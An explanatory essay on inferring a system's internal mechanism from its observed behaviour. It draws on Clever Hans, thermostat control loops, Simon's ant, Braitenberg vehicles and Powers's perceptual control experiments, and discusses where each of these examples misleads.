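# Inferring internal mechanisms from observed behaviour: when side effects reveal how a system works, and when they mislead

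## What can be observed from outside a system, and what must be inferred?

People often know a system only by its behaviour. A biologist films an animal without seeing its nervous system at work, an engineer receives a sealed device without drawings, and a tester reads an AI model's output without knowing what computation produced it. Each wants to infer the *mechanism*, the internal parts and causal links that produce the behaviour. This inference fails in regular ways, especially for systems that hold some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The visible actions of such a system vary with outside disturbances, so they can provide a lot of information about its surroundings and little about its internal parts.

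Observers often confuse three questions: what a system does, what its goal is, and how it works. A system need not have a mind to have a goal in this sense, which is the result it would act to restore if something disturbed it. A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

### A horse that gave correct answers

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing a horse called Clever Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Hans tapped out answers to sums and to questions about the calendar and musical chords. Pfungst, a psychologist working under Carl Stumpf, investigated the case and gives the full account in *Clever Hans* (1911). Some evidence counted against fraud, the obvious suspicion. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and trick-trainers and thousands of visitors watched for months without finding a regular signal. A commission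 of thirteen men reported in September 1904 that it had found no deliberate tricks. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, although the commission had not asked that. Stumpf, a member of the commission, wrote that the later investigation addressed a different question: "What is the mechanism of the process?"

In an ordinary show the questioner knew the answer, so a horse that calculated and a horse that somehow read the questioner would tap the same number. Pfungst separated the two explanations by asking questions to which nobody present knew the answer. He held up cards with numerals so that only the horse could see them, and he alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the number, so that tiredness or sulking could not explain the errors. Hans got 98% of 42 trials right when the questioner knew the number and 8% of 49 when the questioner did not.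 In one run, von Osten asked the questions, and Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten had not seen, then 8 when von Osten had seen it.

Hans also did poorly at arithmetic when his questioners didn't know the answer. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. He gave the right sum in 3 of 31 trials. When the men repeated each problem knowing the total, he was right in 29 of 31.

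A separate experiment with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. (Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* wrongly attributes the 6% to trials in which von Osten did not know the answer.) Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten instead of the horse. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was making these movements.

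Hans the horse did give correct answers, but the calculation took place in the questioner's head. The answers came from a loop in which the questioner watched the hoof and Hans watched the questioner. The obvious guess is that Hans wanted the bread and carrots that followed a right answer, but the taps themselves are no more evidence for that than for a liking for arithmetic.

Some of the details that most impressed spectators also came from the questioner's movements. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, which people took for intelligence. Pfungst found that the speed depended on how far the questioner leaned over, and von Osten leaned further for large numbers. Sometimes Hans raised his hoof for one tap too many and drew it back in mid-air, as if he had caught his own mistake. This happened when the questioner's head jerk came slightly late. Both details were evidence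 of how Hans produced his answers, but only to someone who knew what they varied with.

### The loop in a room thermostat

A room thermostat is a simple control system. It is a better example for defining the terms than Hans because its loop has no hidden part, whereas his ran through a person and a movement that nobody had noticed. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes a control system as a device that can keep some measurable property of its environment at or near a set value, whatever else is acting on that property. He excludes things like nails, which also keep an object in place but do not draw on a source of energy to do so.

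The thermostat's *controlled variable*, the quantity it keeps near a set value, is the air temperature at its sensor. The *reference value* is the temperature set on the dial, say 20 degrees. The *output* is the action by which the system affects the controlled variable, here the heat from the boiler. A *disturbance* is any other influence on the room's temperature, such as frost outside, an open window or a roomful of guests. The *feedback function* is the physical link through which the output reaches the sensor, made up of pipes, radiators and air. An ordinary thermostat has no outdoor sensor, so a cold night affects it only by changing the temperature of the room.

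Two lines describe the whole arrangement:

*o* = *k*(*r* − *p*)

*p* = *o* + *d*

The first line describes the system. The controlled variable is *p* (for "perception", since a control system acts on what its sensor registers), and *r* is the reference value. The error, *r* − *p*, is how many degrees too cold the room is. The output *o* is the error multiplied by *k*, which is how strongly the system reacts to each degree of error. The second line describes the environment. The actual temperature is the sum of *o*, the degrees that the heating adds, and the disturbance *d*, the temperature that the room would have without heating. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, writes the same equations with extra multipliers for the sensor and the feedback function, both of which are set to 1 here.

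*Loop gain* measures how strongly the loop opposes a deviation in the controlled variable. Suppose the room becomes one degree colder. The first line turns that degree into *k* extra units of output, and the second turns those units into a push of *k* degrees in the warm direction. The loop gain is the product of all the factors around the loop, so its size here is *k*. Engineers give it a minus sign because the push opposes the deviation. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, applied this analysis to people keeping a mark steady on a screen and estimated that their loop gain was typically at least 30 in size.

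Suppose the thermostat's output is also 30 times the error, with the dial set to 20 degrees. On a mild day, the room would be at 4.5 degrees without heating. With heating it is at 19.5, because the error of 0.5 produces an output of 15, which adds 15 degrees to the 4.5. In a hard frost, the room would drop to −1.7 degrees without heating. With heating it is at 19.3, and the output is 21. Between the two days, the disturbance changes by 6.2 degrees and the output by 6, while the room temperature changes by 0.2.

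The two lines hold at the same moment, rather than describing successive steps in which the room cools and then the boiler responds. As Marken puts it, input is causing output while output is causing input. Real devices differ in detail from the first line. Many household thermostats just switch the boiler on and off. The controller in Kennaway's first example keeps raising its output as long as any error remains, which removes even the leftover half degree when the disturbance is steady.

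### Why the wrong variable catches the eye

Someone outside the house can see smoke from the flue, hear the boiler and later read the gas bill. All of these change with the weather. The room temperature hardly changes, so nothing seems to be acting on it. The better the heating system controls the temperature, the less there is to notice about it, even though controlling it is the system's purpose.

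Powers showed this in the first of his experiments. A practised subject used a handle to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots, while a computer added a slow, random disturbance to the bar's position. The subject could sense the disturbance only through the bar. Over a one-minute run, the bar typically strayed by about 2% of the full scale, while the handle's movement mirrored the disturbance. A bystander asked to describe the subject's behaviour would surely describe the handle's movement. He might also mistake the close relation between disturbance and handle for a property of the subject, an error Powers called the *behavioural illusion*.

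The reference value can be even harder to observe. A thermostat shows it on the dial, but Powers argues that in an animal, internal processes set it and nobody outside can access it, so an observer can only infer it from the state to which the controlled variable keeps returning. The subject in his experiment could just as well hold the bar above or below the dots, and did so when asked to choose another position.

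A thermostat-controlled boiler that keeps a room at 20 degrees also burns fuel and makes noise. These are *side effects*, results of a system's actions that the system does not control. If the owner fits a quieter boiler, the thermostat does nothing to bring the noise back. Side effects can still matter a great deal to someone else. A householder who turns down the dial whenever the gas bill rises is controlling spending, which is a side effect for the thermostat. In Marken's example, a pilot flying on instruments controls the displayed pitch and roll, and the aircraft's real attitude is, strictly, a side effect of keeping the display right.

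Powers held that side effects reveal nothing about the principles of control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had drawn a control loop with an arrow marked "output" leaving it, and Powers wanted to relabel that arrow "irrelevant side effects". "Irrelevant" is fair if it means that the loop would work the same without them, but it is too strong as a rule about evidence, at least outside the loops Powers had in mind. When Hans's hoof turned back in mid-air, the movement served no purpose in the horse's performance, but it showed that he did not know in advance which tap would be the last.

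### Watching and intervening

Observing a system means recording its variables as they occur, while intervening means setting or disturbing one of them from outside to see what follows. Marken illustrates the difference with a parable from the psychologist William James. Iron filings move towards a magnet and Romeo moves towards Juliet, and to someone who only watches, both seem equally determined to arrive. A card placed between the filings and the magnet stops the filings, but Romeo finds a way over a wall placed between him and Juliet. The obstacle shows that only Romeo changes his path to reach the same end.

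If a record shows that a room's temperature stayed within a fraction of a degree all winter, the cause could be a thermostat or the thick walls of a cellar. Running an electric heater in the room would distinguish the two. A cellar would warm up, but in a room with a thermostat, the boiler would cut back and the temperature would hardly change. This idea of disturbing a variable to see whether something cancels the expected change underlies what Powers called the test for the controlled quantity, now usually called the *Test for the Controlled Variable*.

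What an intervention reveals depends on where it enters the loop. The heater in the room adds to *d* and leaves both lines of the loop in force, and it gives evidence about what the thermostat keeps steady. Setting *p* itself is much harder, because the system counteracts any change. One way is to put the sensor in a small box held at 19 degrees. The second line then no longer holds, because the boiler can heat the house without warming the sensor, and the output depends on the first line alone. With the dial at 20, the output shows *k* directly, which gives evidence about how strongly the thermostat reacts.

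Pfungst needed an intervention to settle the case of the horse. Sceptics had suggested that the questioner's head moved after the hoof had stopped, in reaction to it. Observers with stop-watches tried to establish the order. In five of one observer's first nine timings of von Osten, the horse appeared to move first. Von Osten's movements were so slight that the observers noticed them late. With practice, their results shifted towards the order that Pfungst expected, but the figures for von Osten never became fully consistent.

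Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent forward until the count had reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, did not move until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. Even without a question, Hans would start tapping whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note.

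## Does a complicated path mean a complicated mechanism?

Clever Hans could answer a great variety of questions because his questioners could answer them. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1996) describes a case in which the variety in an animal's behaviour comes from the ground it walks on. His chapter *The Psychology of Thinking* opens with an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant climbs a steep little dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, and stops to meet another ant. Simon sketches its path and shows the unlabelled sketch to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, a boat tacking between islands, or even a student's search for a proof.

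Simon then asks why the path is not straight. The ant has a general sense of where home lies, but it cannot foresee the obstacles on the way. It deals with each one when it gets there, so it can easily be trapped in a long detour. The bends in the path therefore correspond to slopes and pebbles. A full description of the path would be long, but most of it would describe the beach. Simon adds that another small creature with the same home might well follow a very similar path.

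That remark lets us predict what would happen with a different animal on the same beach. It holds only under certain conditions, because the path does depend on the animal, at least on its size, how it moves and how far ahead it can sense. A beetle that could fly would go straight home, and a dog would step over the pebbles. Simon would build these features into a mechanical ant and add a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and trying a way round anything it cannot climb. He asks how different its behaviour would be from the real ant's. Grey Walter had already built an electromechanical "turtle" that explored a surface and returned to its nest to recharge, so the idea was not far-fetched.

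Simon therefore hypothesises that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour over time largely reflects the complexity of its environment.

### What the ant's path leaves open

Complex behaviour does not entail a complex mechanism, and one simple machine that follows an irregular path is enough to prove this. Anil Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* argues more generally that behaviour is an interaction between an agent and its environment, which an observer divides up and labels. The labels need not match anything inside the agent. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz grouped the various things that mother ducks do with their young under "parenting behaviour", then found that quite different stimuli triggered each of them and that they had only the duckling in common.

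The path alone does not support the further claim that the ant's mechanism is simple. An animal with an elaborate memory that it did not need on this beach could leave the same track. Simon calls his hypothesis empirical and proposes testing whether a few simple properties can account for the ant's behaviour on this beach and similar ones. If the mechanical ant's tracks matched the real ant's, that would show that a few rules are enough to produce such tracks, but not that the ant uses those rules. The "general sense of where home lies" may also depend on a good deal of machinery, since desert ants, for instance, track distance by something like counting steps.

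When Simon calls the ant simple, he means that a short list of rules, together with a map of the beach, would predict its track. He grants that ants are complex at the level of cells and molecules, but he thinks these details may hardly affect how the ant deals with the beach. An ant with a vast number of internal parts and causal links could therefore still be simple in this sense. Simon accepts this because he thinks very different mechanisms often do the same job. His examples include birds and aeroplanes, and clocks driven by weights or by batteries. Someone who sees only the hands of an accurate clock cannot tell which of the two drives it.

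### Machines that look frightened or aggressive

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave clearer examples than the ant, because he specified all the wiring. In his book *Vehicles* (1984), he imagined a series of small machines, beginning with very simple ones. One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two back wheels. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and more light makes that motor run faster. A lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster than the right, which steers the machine to the right, away from the lamp. The machine slows down as the light fades, so it spends most of its time in dim places, and Braitenberg expected an observer to call it a coward.

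If the two wires cross, each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side. The machine now turns towards the lamp, speeds up as it gets closer and crashes into it, so the same observer would call it aggressive.

Neither machine contains a part for fear or aggression, and the two differ only in where the wires go. In an evenly lit room, each machine's two sensors would give the same reading, so both machines would drive straight ahead. They would also both drive straight at a lamp directly in front of them. An observer who saw only these situations could not tell the machines apart, but with a lamp off to one side he could do so in seconds. Even then, he would have to know already that these were the only two possible wirings, because a small computer running a program could steer in the same way.

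Braitenberg called the general difficulty the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. According to the web page *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the law is that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way. Many designs could produce the same behaviour, and the analyst has to find the right one, while the inventor needs only one that works. The Brown University course notes *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* describe this difficulty and a second one, which is that even someone with the complete wiring diagram may find it hard to explain how the wiring leads to the behaviour.

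Braitenberg also thought that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity (quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors*, 2015). His vehicles show how this can happen, but because he invented them, they are not evidence of how often it does. Cosma Shalizi's review of Braitenberg's book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, more carefully suggests that nature's way of doing things is perhaps not too complicated to understand.

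Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues later built a version of the two-sensor vehicle and used it to test the methods of their own field (*On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, 2009). They connected a Lego robot with two ultrasonic "eyes" to a network of living cortical neurons in culture. A program steered the robot to avoid obstacles, using the order in which eight of the neurons first fired after each signal from the eyes.

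The researchers then imagined a physiologist who did not know this and suspected that the network's overall firing rate carried the message, no matter which neurons fired. They trained a statistical classifier on the firing rates alone, and it identified which eye had triggered the signal with an accuracy of about 0.9 on data not used in training. Marom and colleagues remark that few physiologists would look for another theory after a result like that. Yet the theory was wrong, because the robot's program never used the firing rates, even though they contained the information. This physiologist also had recordings of the neurons, far more evidence than an observer of the robot's path would have.

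### What an overloaded bridge reveals

Simon describes an artefact or an animal as a meeting point between an inner environment, its own substance and organisation, and an outer environment, its surroundings. He thought that a system's behaviour sometimes reveals its inner environment, but that if the system is well adapted to its task, an observer can often predict its behaviour from its goal and surroundings alone. Someone who knows little about animal biology can guess from the Arctic snow that many of the animals there will be white. Economists predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales tax without knowing how the firm makes decisions.

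One of Simon's examples, from a 1919 patent, is an electric motor that moves the bed of a planing machine back and forth. Lugs on the bed push a lever that reverses the motor at the end of each stroke, so a record of the motor's movements over time would reflect the distance between the lugs. But if the task requires quicker reversals than the motor can manage, the reversals will lag by an amount that depends on the motor. Simon says the properties of the inner system then "show through".

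A bridge in ordinary use is just a fairly smooth, level surface for vehicles, and people learn the physical properties of its materials only when it is overloaded. Similarly, on a night so cold that the room cools even with the boiler running at full power, how far the temperature falls below the thermostat's setting depends on how powerful the boiler is.

However, Simon says that we learn from a taxing environment mainly about the parts of a system that limit its performance. The cold room is evidence of the boiler's maximum power, but not of whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a chip. The observer also needs to know what the system was supposed to do. A motor that reverses late may have reached its limit, or someone may have set its controller for a slower stroke.

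### From ants to people

Simon next replaced the word "ant" with "human being" and proposed the same hypothesis, with two qualifications. He limited it to thinking, although he believed it held for the whole person. He also treated the contents of memory less as part of the person than as part of the environment to which the person adapts. On this view, people's behaviour in solving a problem should mostly reflect the structure of the problem and reveal only a few inner limits.

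His main example is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D = 5

There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. At a minute each, trying them all would take a person about three years of forty-hour weeks. People often solve the puzzle anyway, because they search selectively. One method is to assign digits one letter at a time and abandon a branch as soon as it leads to a contradiction. This reduces the search to 68 branches, which Simon thinks should take about ten minutes with pencil and paper.

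A better method starts with the columns that allow the fewest possibilities. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The second column from the left reads O + E = O, which can be true only if E is 0 or 9. Since T is already 0, E must be 9. A few more steps like this leave only six possibilities to try.

Simon argues that once a solver has chosen a strategy, the course of the search depends only on the puzzle. An observer could probably work out the strategy. The observer could also learn something from the solver's mistakes about the limits of memory and the speed of basic mental operations, but would be unlikely to learn anything specific about the nervous system. Apart from their strategies, the only human characteristic that showed strongly in Simon's subjects was a small short-term memory. They forgot where they were in the search, which digits they had already assigned,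 and what they had assumed.

Simon found similar limits in other laboratory tasks. People can repeat back about seven familiar units, or "chunks", but only about two if another task interrupts them. Storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes roughly eight seconds. He was satisfied with figures that were constant "to a factor of two".

Simon also discusses experiments by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a limit on chess masters' memory revealed something about how it worked. De Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters could replace 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the same number of pieces stood at random on the board, the masters did only marginally better than the weak players. Simon concluded that the masters remembered familiar relations among the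 pieces rather than a picture of the board. Exceptional visual memory would also explain their success with real positions, but not their poor performance with random ones.

This is good evidence that particular limits exist and recur across tasks, but weaker evidence that human thinking is "quite simple". By Simon's own account, a well-adapted system reveals little of its inner structure, so good performance on a puzzle would look much the same whether that structure was simple or complicated. He acknowledges that there may be other limits these experiments do not reveal.

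### Objections to the step from ants to people

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked this step a few years after the book appeared. Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that Simon had gone "with a single stroke of the pen" from the irrelevance of microscopic details inside an ant to the irrelevance of a person's whole inner environment. This objection would be decisive if Simon's argument were just the swap of words, but Simon offered the new sentence as a hypothesis and then looked for evidence. He also did not treat the inner environment as irrelevant, since the limits of short-term memory are part of it. Weizenbaum also quotes Simon's belief that the hypothesis holds for the whole person, but leaves out the second half of that sentence, where Simon decides to analyse only cognition.

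Weizenbaum's better objection is to the choice of evidence. Simon's examples, such as solving letter puzzles, attaining concepts and memorising, come mostly from laboratory psychology. Weizenbaum compares such evidence to a circle of light cast by the scientist's own presuppositions, with darkness beyond it. Experimenters design these tasks so that the problem constrains what people do, which makes behaviour more likely to follow the problem. Simon sketched extensions to emotion and motivation in other papers, but the experiments in the chapter do not test them.

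Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that an agent's body as well as its brain is part of its thinking, make a different criticism. The philosopher John Haugeland read Simon as promising that people would be easier to understand than expected, because much of the complexity in their behaviour is external to them and "hence external to our problem". Haugeland held that interaction with the environment is always causally dense. If he is right, a psychologist who sets the environment aside leaves out part of what needs explaining.

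Miłkowski (2017), in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*, calls this reading of Simon "a huge simplification". He points to the computer models that Simon and Allen Newell built of how individual people solved the letter puzzles. They based the models on what each person said while thinking aloud, and also used eye-tracking. The subjects differed in method as well as speed. Some saw that the columns formed an equation, while others tried digits one letter at a time. They all had the same puzzle, so the puzzle cannot explain these differences. Newell and Simon also noted that a person given such a task might go to sleep or argue with the experimenter.

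Miłkowski also doubts that bodily differences explain much here, since people with very different bodies can play chess equally well. He attributes the differences in method mainly to what people have learned. Simon says that people with more experience of mathematics tend to use more sophisticated strategies, though Miłkowski reports that no one has studied how mathematical education affects the way people approach these puzzles.

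This answers the charge that Simon ignored the person, but it makes his claim that people are "quite simple" harder to defend. If people solve the same puzzle by different methods, the methods are part of what produces their behaviour. Simon can still call the person simple because he counts learned strategies as contents of memory, and memory as part of the environment. As Miłkowski notes, Simon admitted "a certain arbitrariness" in where the boundary between inner and outer goes. Testers of AI models have to draw a similar line, because the tools and prompts around a model can change its score. Simon's boundary suits a search for limits that all people share, but a psychologist who wants to predict how a particular person will tackle the next puzzle has to count that person's learned methods as part of the mechanism.

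## Why can a regular response say more about the environment than about the system?

Researchers often study an animal or a person by changing something in the surroundings by measured amounts and plotting the response. Powers argued that when the subject strongly opposes the disturbances that reach it, a smooth curve in this plot mostly describes the physical link between the subject's action and its own sensor. It is therefore often a mistake to treat the curve as a property of the subject, because a very different system in the same surroundings would produce nearly the same curve.

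### Two equations for any system

Powers assumed very little about the system at the start. In the letters used earlier for the thermostat, his two equations are:

*o* = *f*(*p*)

*p* = *g*(*o*) + *h*(*d*)

The function *f* stands for everything inside the system that turns what it senses into what it does. *g* is the feedback function, and *h* is the link through which the disturbance reaches the sensor. In the thermostat, *f* multiplied the error by *k*, while *g* and *h* both multiplied by 1. Here all three can be curves of almost any shape.

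As before, both equations are assumed to hold at the same moment, just as people treat the two ends of a lever as moving together and ignore the waves that travel along the metal. This works as long as the loop settles much faster than the disturbance changes.

Suppose that the output has no effect on the sensor, so *g*(*o*) is zero. The sensor then registers only *h*(*d*), and the output is:

*o* = *f*(*h*(*d*))

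An experimenter who knows *h* can vary the disturbance, plot the output and read off *f*, which is what people hope to learn from such an experiment.

With strong negative feedback, the result is different. The controlled variable hardly moves from *p*\*, the value it has when there is no disturbance. The second equation then requires *g*(*o*) to be almost equal to *p*\* − *h*(*d*), so:

*o* ≈ *g*⁻¹(*p*\* − *h*(*d*))

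Here *g*⁻¹, the inverse of the feedback function, gives the output needed to produce a given effect on the sensor. The function *f* has dropped out of the equation. It still keeps *p* near *p*\* and helps to determine *p*\*, but its shape has almost no effect on the plot. The behavioural illusion is to mistake this curve for *f*. Powers compared it to an experimenter's nightmare of realising too late that the design of his experiment forced the results.

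### How strong the feedback has to be

Powers sorted systems by their loop gain. If the gain is zero, there is no feedback, so the disturbance causes the output in a simple chain. He doubted that any organism normally works this way, because what an animal does nearly always affects what it senses next.

If the loop gain is positive, the output adds to the disturbance instead of opposing it. The amount added equals the disturbance at a gain of 0.5, and is nine times as large at 0.9 and ninety-nine times as large at 0.99. At a gain of 1 or more, the system runs away or oscillates. Muscles tire and surroundings change, so an animal could hardly stay within the narrow range where this amplification would be useful. Powers therefore expected systems with positive loop gain to be rare in nature.

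When the loop gain is negative and has size *L*, the output cancels a fraction *L*/(1 + *L*) of the disturbance. Powers fitted simulations to people's tracking and found a typical minimum gain of −30. At that gain, the output cancels 30/31 of the disturbance, so treating the cancellation as perfect gives an error of about 3%.

Powers also argued more generally that most behaviour is of this kind. Animals react to small changes, and their actions have large effects on what they sense, so the loop gain must be large. Their behaviour seldom runs out of control, so the sign of the gain must be negative. The argument is plausible for continuous activities such as steering or balancing, but Powers added that only detailed study of individual cases would settle the question.

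### Doubling the system's gain

The thermostat's equations show how little of the system is visible. If the reference value is 0, then *o* = −*kp*. Substituting *p* = *o* + *d* gives *o* = −*k*(*o* + *d*), so *o* = −*kd*/(1 + *k*). The table compares this result with a case without feedback and a case where each unit of output has twice the effect on the controlled variable.

| System | Environment | Output | Controlled variable |
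|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 30 | no feedback: *p* = *d* | −30*d* | *d* |
| *k* = 60 | no feedback: *p* = *d* | −60*d* | *d* |
| *k* = 30 | *p* = *o* + *d* | −0.968*d* | 0.032*d* |
| *k* = 60 | *p* = *o* + *d* | −0.984*d* | 0.016*d* |
| *k* = 30 | *p* = 2*o* + *d* | −0.492*d* | 0.016*d* |

Doubling the strength of a system's reaction doubles the slope when there is no feedback, but changes it by less than 2% when there is, a difference that could easily be lost in the scatter of behavioural data. Changing the environment instead cuts the slope almost in half. An observer who did not know about that change might conclude that the system had become half as responsive, although the system itself had not changed.

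The controlled variable does depend on *k*, since the small leftover error halves when *k* doubles. But the error also halves in the last row, so even measuring it precisely would give the gain of the whole loop rather than *k* alone.

### A bird that follows a bug

One of Powers's examples is a bird whose eyes do not move in its head. When a bug crosses its line of sight, the bird turns its head to follow. An observer who measures both angles will find that when the bug moves ten degrees, the head turns very nearly ten degrees, and when the bug moves twenty, the head turns very nearly twenty. This regularity does not show that the bird's nervous system has a precise, linear rule for turning the stimulus of the bug's image on the retina into a movement.

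Powers pointed out that this explanation contradicts itself. If the head follows the bug well, the bug's image stays almost still on the retina, so the rule has no large image movement to work on. The straight line comes from geometry, because one degree of head movement shifts the image exactly as much as one degree of bug movement, in the opposite direction. The bird's own *f* could be curved, and could vary from hour to hour, without noticeably changing the line, as long as the loop gain stayed high. The line does show that the bird keeps the image almost still.

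### A rat that works for its food

Powers's second example comes from experiments on learning. On a *fixed-ratio schedule*, a rat receives one pellet of food for every *n* presses of a lever, so the feedback function is division by *n*. If the rat keeps its food supply at two pellets a minute, it must press 10 times a minute when *n* is 5 and 20 times when *n* is 10. The rate of pressing rises in proportion to *n*, and this proportion comes from the apparatus.

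The same equations predict the effect of free food. If the experimenter drops one pellet a minute into the dish, the rat needs to earn only one more, and at two free pellets a minute it should stop pressing. Powers cited work from 1966 that agreed with this prediction. He concluded that such an experiment shows only that the animal controls its rate of feeding and what rate it maintains. A large change in behaviour need not mean that anything in the animal has changed.

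Other experiments support the prediction over part of the range. In *Willingness to work for sucrose*, mice that had to press eight times instead of four for a sugar solution made twice as many presses and drank the same volume. In *Involvement of Peripheral Opioid Receptors in the Realization of Food Motivation*, hungry rats began a session at 10.5 presses a minute when a pellet required four presses and at 19.5 when it required eight, earning roughly 2.5 pellets a minute in both cases. But they also began at 19.5 when a pellet required sixteen, so they earned pellets about half as fast. Raising the requirement from one press to two cut the amount they ate almost in half. Widholm (2023) tested five pigeons with ratios from 4 to 256, and their response rates rose up to a ratio of 16 and then fell.

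The equations predict some levelling off, because requiring more presses for each food delivery weakens the feedback. With *o* = *k*(*r* − *p*) and *p* = *o*/*n*, the pressing rate is *nkr*/(*n* + *k*). This is close to *nr* while *n* is small compared with *k*, but can never exceed *kr*. The equations do not explain why the pigeons' rates fell. Powers noted that excessive effort on extreme schedules would itself act as a disturbance, which is reasonable, but he gave no number to check. In *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, Baum (2025) also uses feedback functions, in a rival model intended to explain why ratio schedules cannot maintain activity when food comes too rarely.

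These experiments can also reveal more about the animal than Powers allowed. Changing *n* without adding free food leaves the first equation unchanged, so each pair of feeding rate and pressing rate must lie on the animal's *f*, if the animal works the same way at every value of *n*. If it controls its food supply perfectly, all the pairs have the same feeding rate and show a single value of *p*. If control is imperfect, they trace a line. *Effects of reinforcement magnitude and ratio values on behaviour* reports such a line in rats, whose response rate fell linearly as the feeding rate rose, as *o* = *k*(*r* − *p*) requires. At higher ratios, however, some of the rats' response rates rose and then fell.

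### Putting a curve between hand and screen

Powers tested his argument on people using the same handle and bar of light as before. In the basic task, the bar's position was the handle's position plus the disturbance, which had almost no frequency components above one cycle every five seconds. Powers had made the disturbance random after a critic suggested that his subjects were memorising the regular waves he used at first.

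The correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above 0.99. The bar's correlation with either one was normally below 0.1, even though the disturbance could affect the subjects only through the bar.

To produce the illusion, Powers programmed a curved feedback function, *g*(*o*) = *Ao* + *Bo*³. He chose *A* and *B* so that the handle's effect per unit of distance from the centre was three times as large at the edges of the screen as in the middle. To keep the bar at zero, the subject would have to move the handle so that *Ao* + *Bo*³ = −*d*. About 300 data points from a practised subject followed this curve closely, and the bar still strayed by only about 2% of full scale. Most subjects noticed no difference. The bend in the curve came from Powers's program, but a psychologist who saw only the plot might have looked for its cause in the subject's muscles or nerves.

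He then made the curve so extreme that its slope reversed near the centre. In that region, a movement that normally corrected the bar's position pushed it further off. A few subjects complained that the handle was broken, but they soon did as well as anyone else. They jumped across that region to the next position where feedback was negative, and elsewhere their movements still followed the inverse of the curve.

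Powers also replaced the person with a computer simulation, which behaved the same way whether its *f* was linear or nonlinear. A more elaborate model, with three levels of control and a little random noise, produced results he could not distinguish from a real subject's, apart from the first move. This is the most direct support for his claim, because he knew the mechanisms differed but could not see the difference in the plots.

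In another experiment, subjects moved the bar up and down in a slow rhythm they chose. At first the handle moved in the same rhythm, so the subjects seemed to be controlling their hand movements. When Powers added the disturbance, the bar kept its rhythm but the handle's movements became irregular. The subjects had been controlling a pattern on the screen, moving their hands in whatever way maintained it.

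Powers also used a display with four bars, each with its own disturbance. One handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. Subjects could hold any one bar steady while the others wandered. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, while covering the others had no effect. When Powers asked subjects to hold something else constant, many were baffled until he gave hints, but most then found that they could keep two bars level with each other or three in a straight line. He counted sixteen such possibilities. The handle always affected all of them, so only the person could determine which one stayed constant. The experiments therefore revealed what the subject was controlling, but very little about how he did it.

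Powers chose these six experiments from dozens he had tried over three years because they were easy to repeat. They are demonstrations more than tests. He wrote that a reader fully understands an experiment once they realise that a perfect control system could produce no other outcome. The experiments show that people can hold a variable steady under these conditions, and the shape of the handle's movements can be derived from that by algebra.

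### Fast disturbances and planned movements

A control loop calculated in instant, alternating steps is stable only for gains below 1 in size. Powers alternated between the two equations in this way to test the objection that an animal senses first, acts next, and only then senses the result, so that each response is a simple reaction after all. With *k* = 30 and a disturbance of 1, the system senses 1 and produces −30, which takes the controlled variable to −29. At the next step it produces 870, and the values keep growing in size.

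But real outputs take time to change, so Powers let the output move only a fraction of the way to its new value at each step. With a fraction of 1/31, the output goes to −0.968, the value in the table, and stays there. With fractions above 2/31, it does not settle. Feedback that arrives in steps therefore gives the same result as feedback without delay, provided the output changes slowly enough for the system's gain.

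That sluggishness limits the argument. A system that changes its output slowly cannot cancel a disturbance that changes quickly, so its delays and strengths affect what an observer sees. In *Intention tremor and deficits of sensory feedback control in multiple sclerosis*, researchers jolted a cursor at up to ten cycles a second, about fifty times the limit in Powers's experiments, and used their subjects' corrections to estimate the subjects' feedback strengths and the mechanics of their arms.

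The argument also doesn't cover ballistic movements, which a person cannot correct once they are under way. Where a dart lands, for example, depends on what the thrower did before it left his hand. He can still adjust his aim from one throw to the next, but that is a slower loop with a different output.

It is harder to say how much of an ordinary continuous movement people plan in advance. People tracking a target on a screen lag behind it when it moves unpredictably, but not when it moves in a repeating wave. Many researchers conclude that the nervous system builds a predictive model of the target. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, suggest a simpler explanation, that people see the target slightly ahead of its true position, in proportion to its speed, and apply ordinary feedback control to the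 position they see. If there is a predictive model, Powers's critic was right to worry about regular waves, since a subject could partly counter them in advance.

### The standing of perceptual control theory

The algebra holds for any system with strong negative feedback, whether or not people work this way. *Perceptual control theory*, Powers's larger theory, adds the claim that behaviour in general is the control of perceptions. Control loops form a hierarchy in which the output of a higher loop sets the reference values of the loops below it. Powers acknowledged in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993) that this was "a minority position". He wrote the paper with colleagues after journals had rejected several of their manuscripts.

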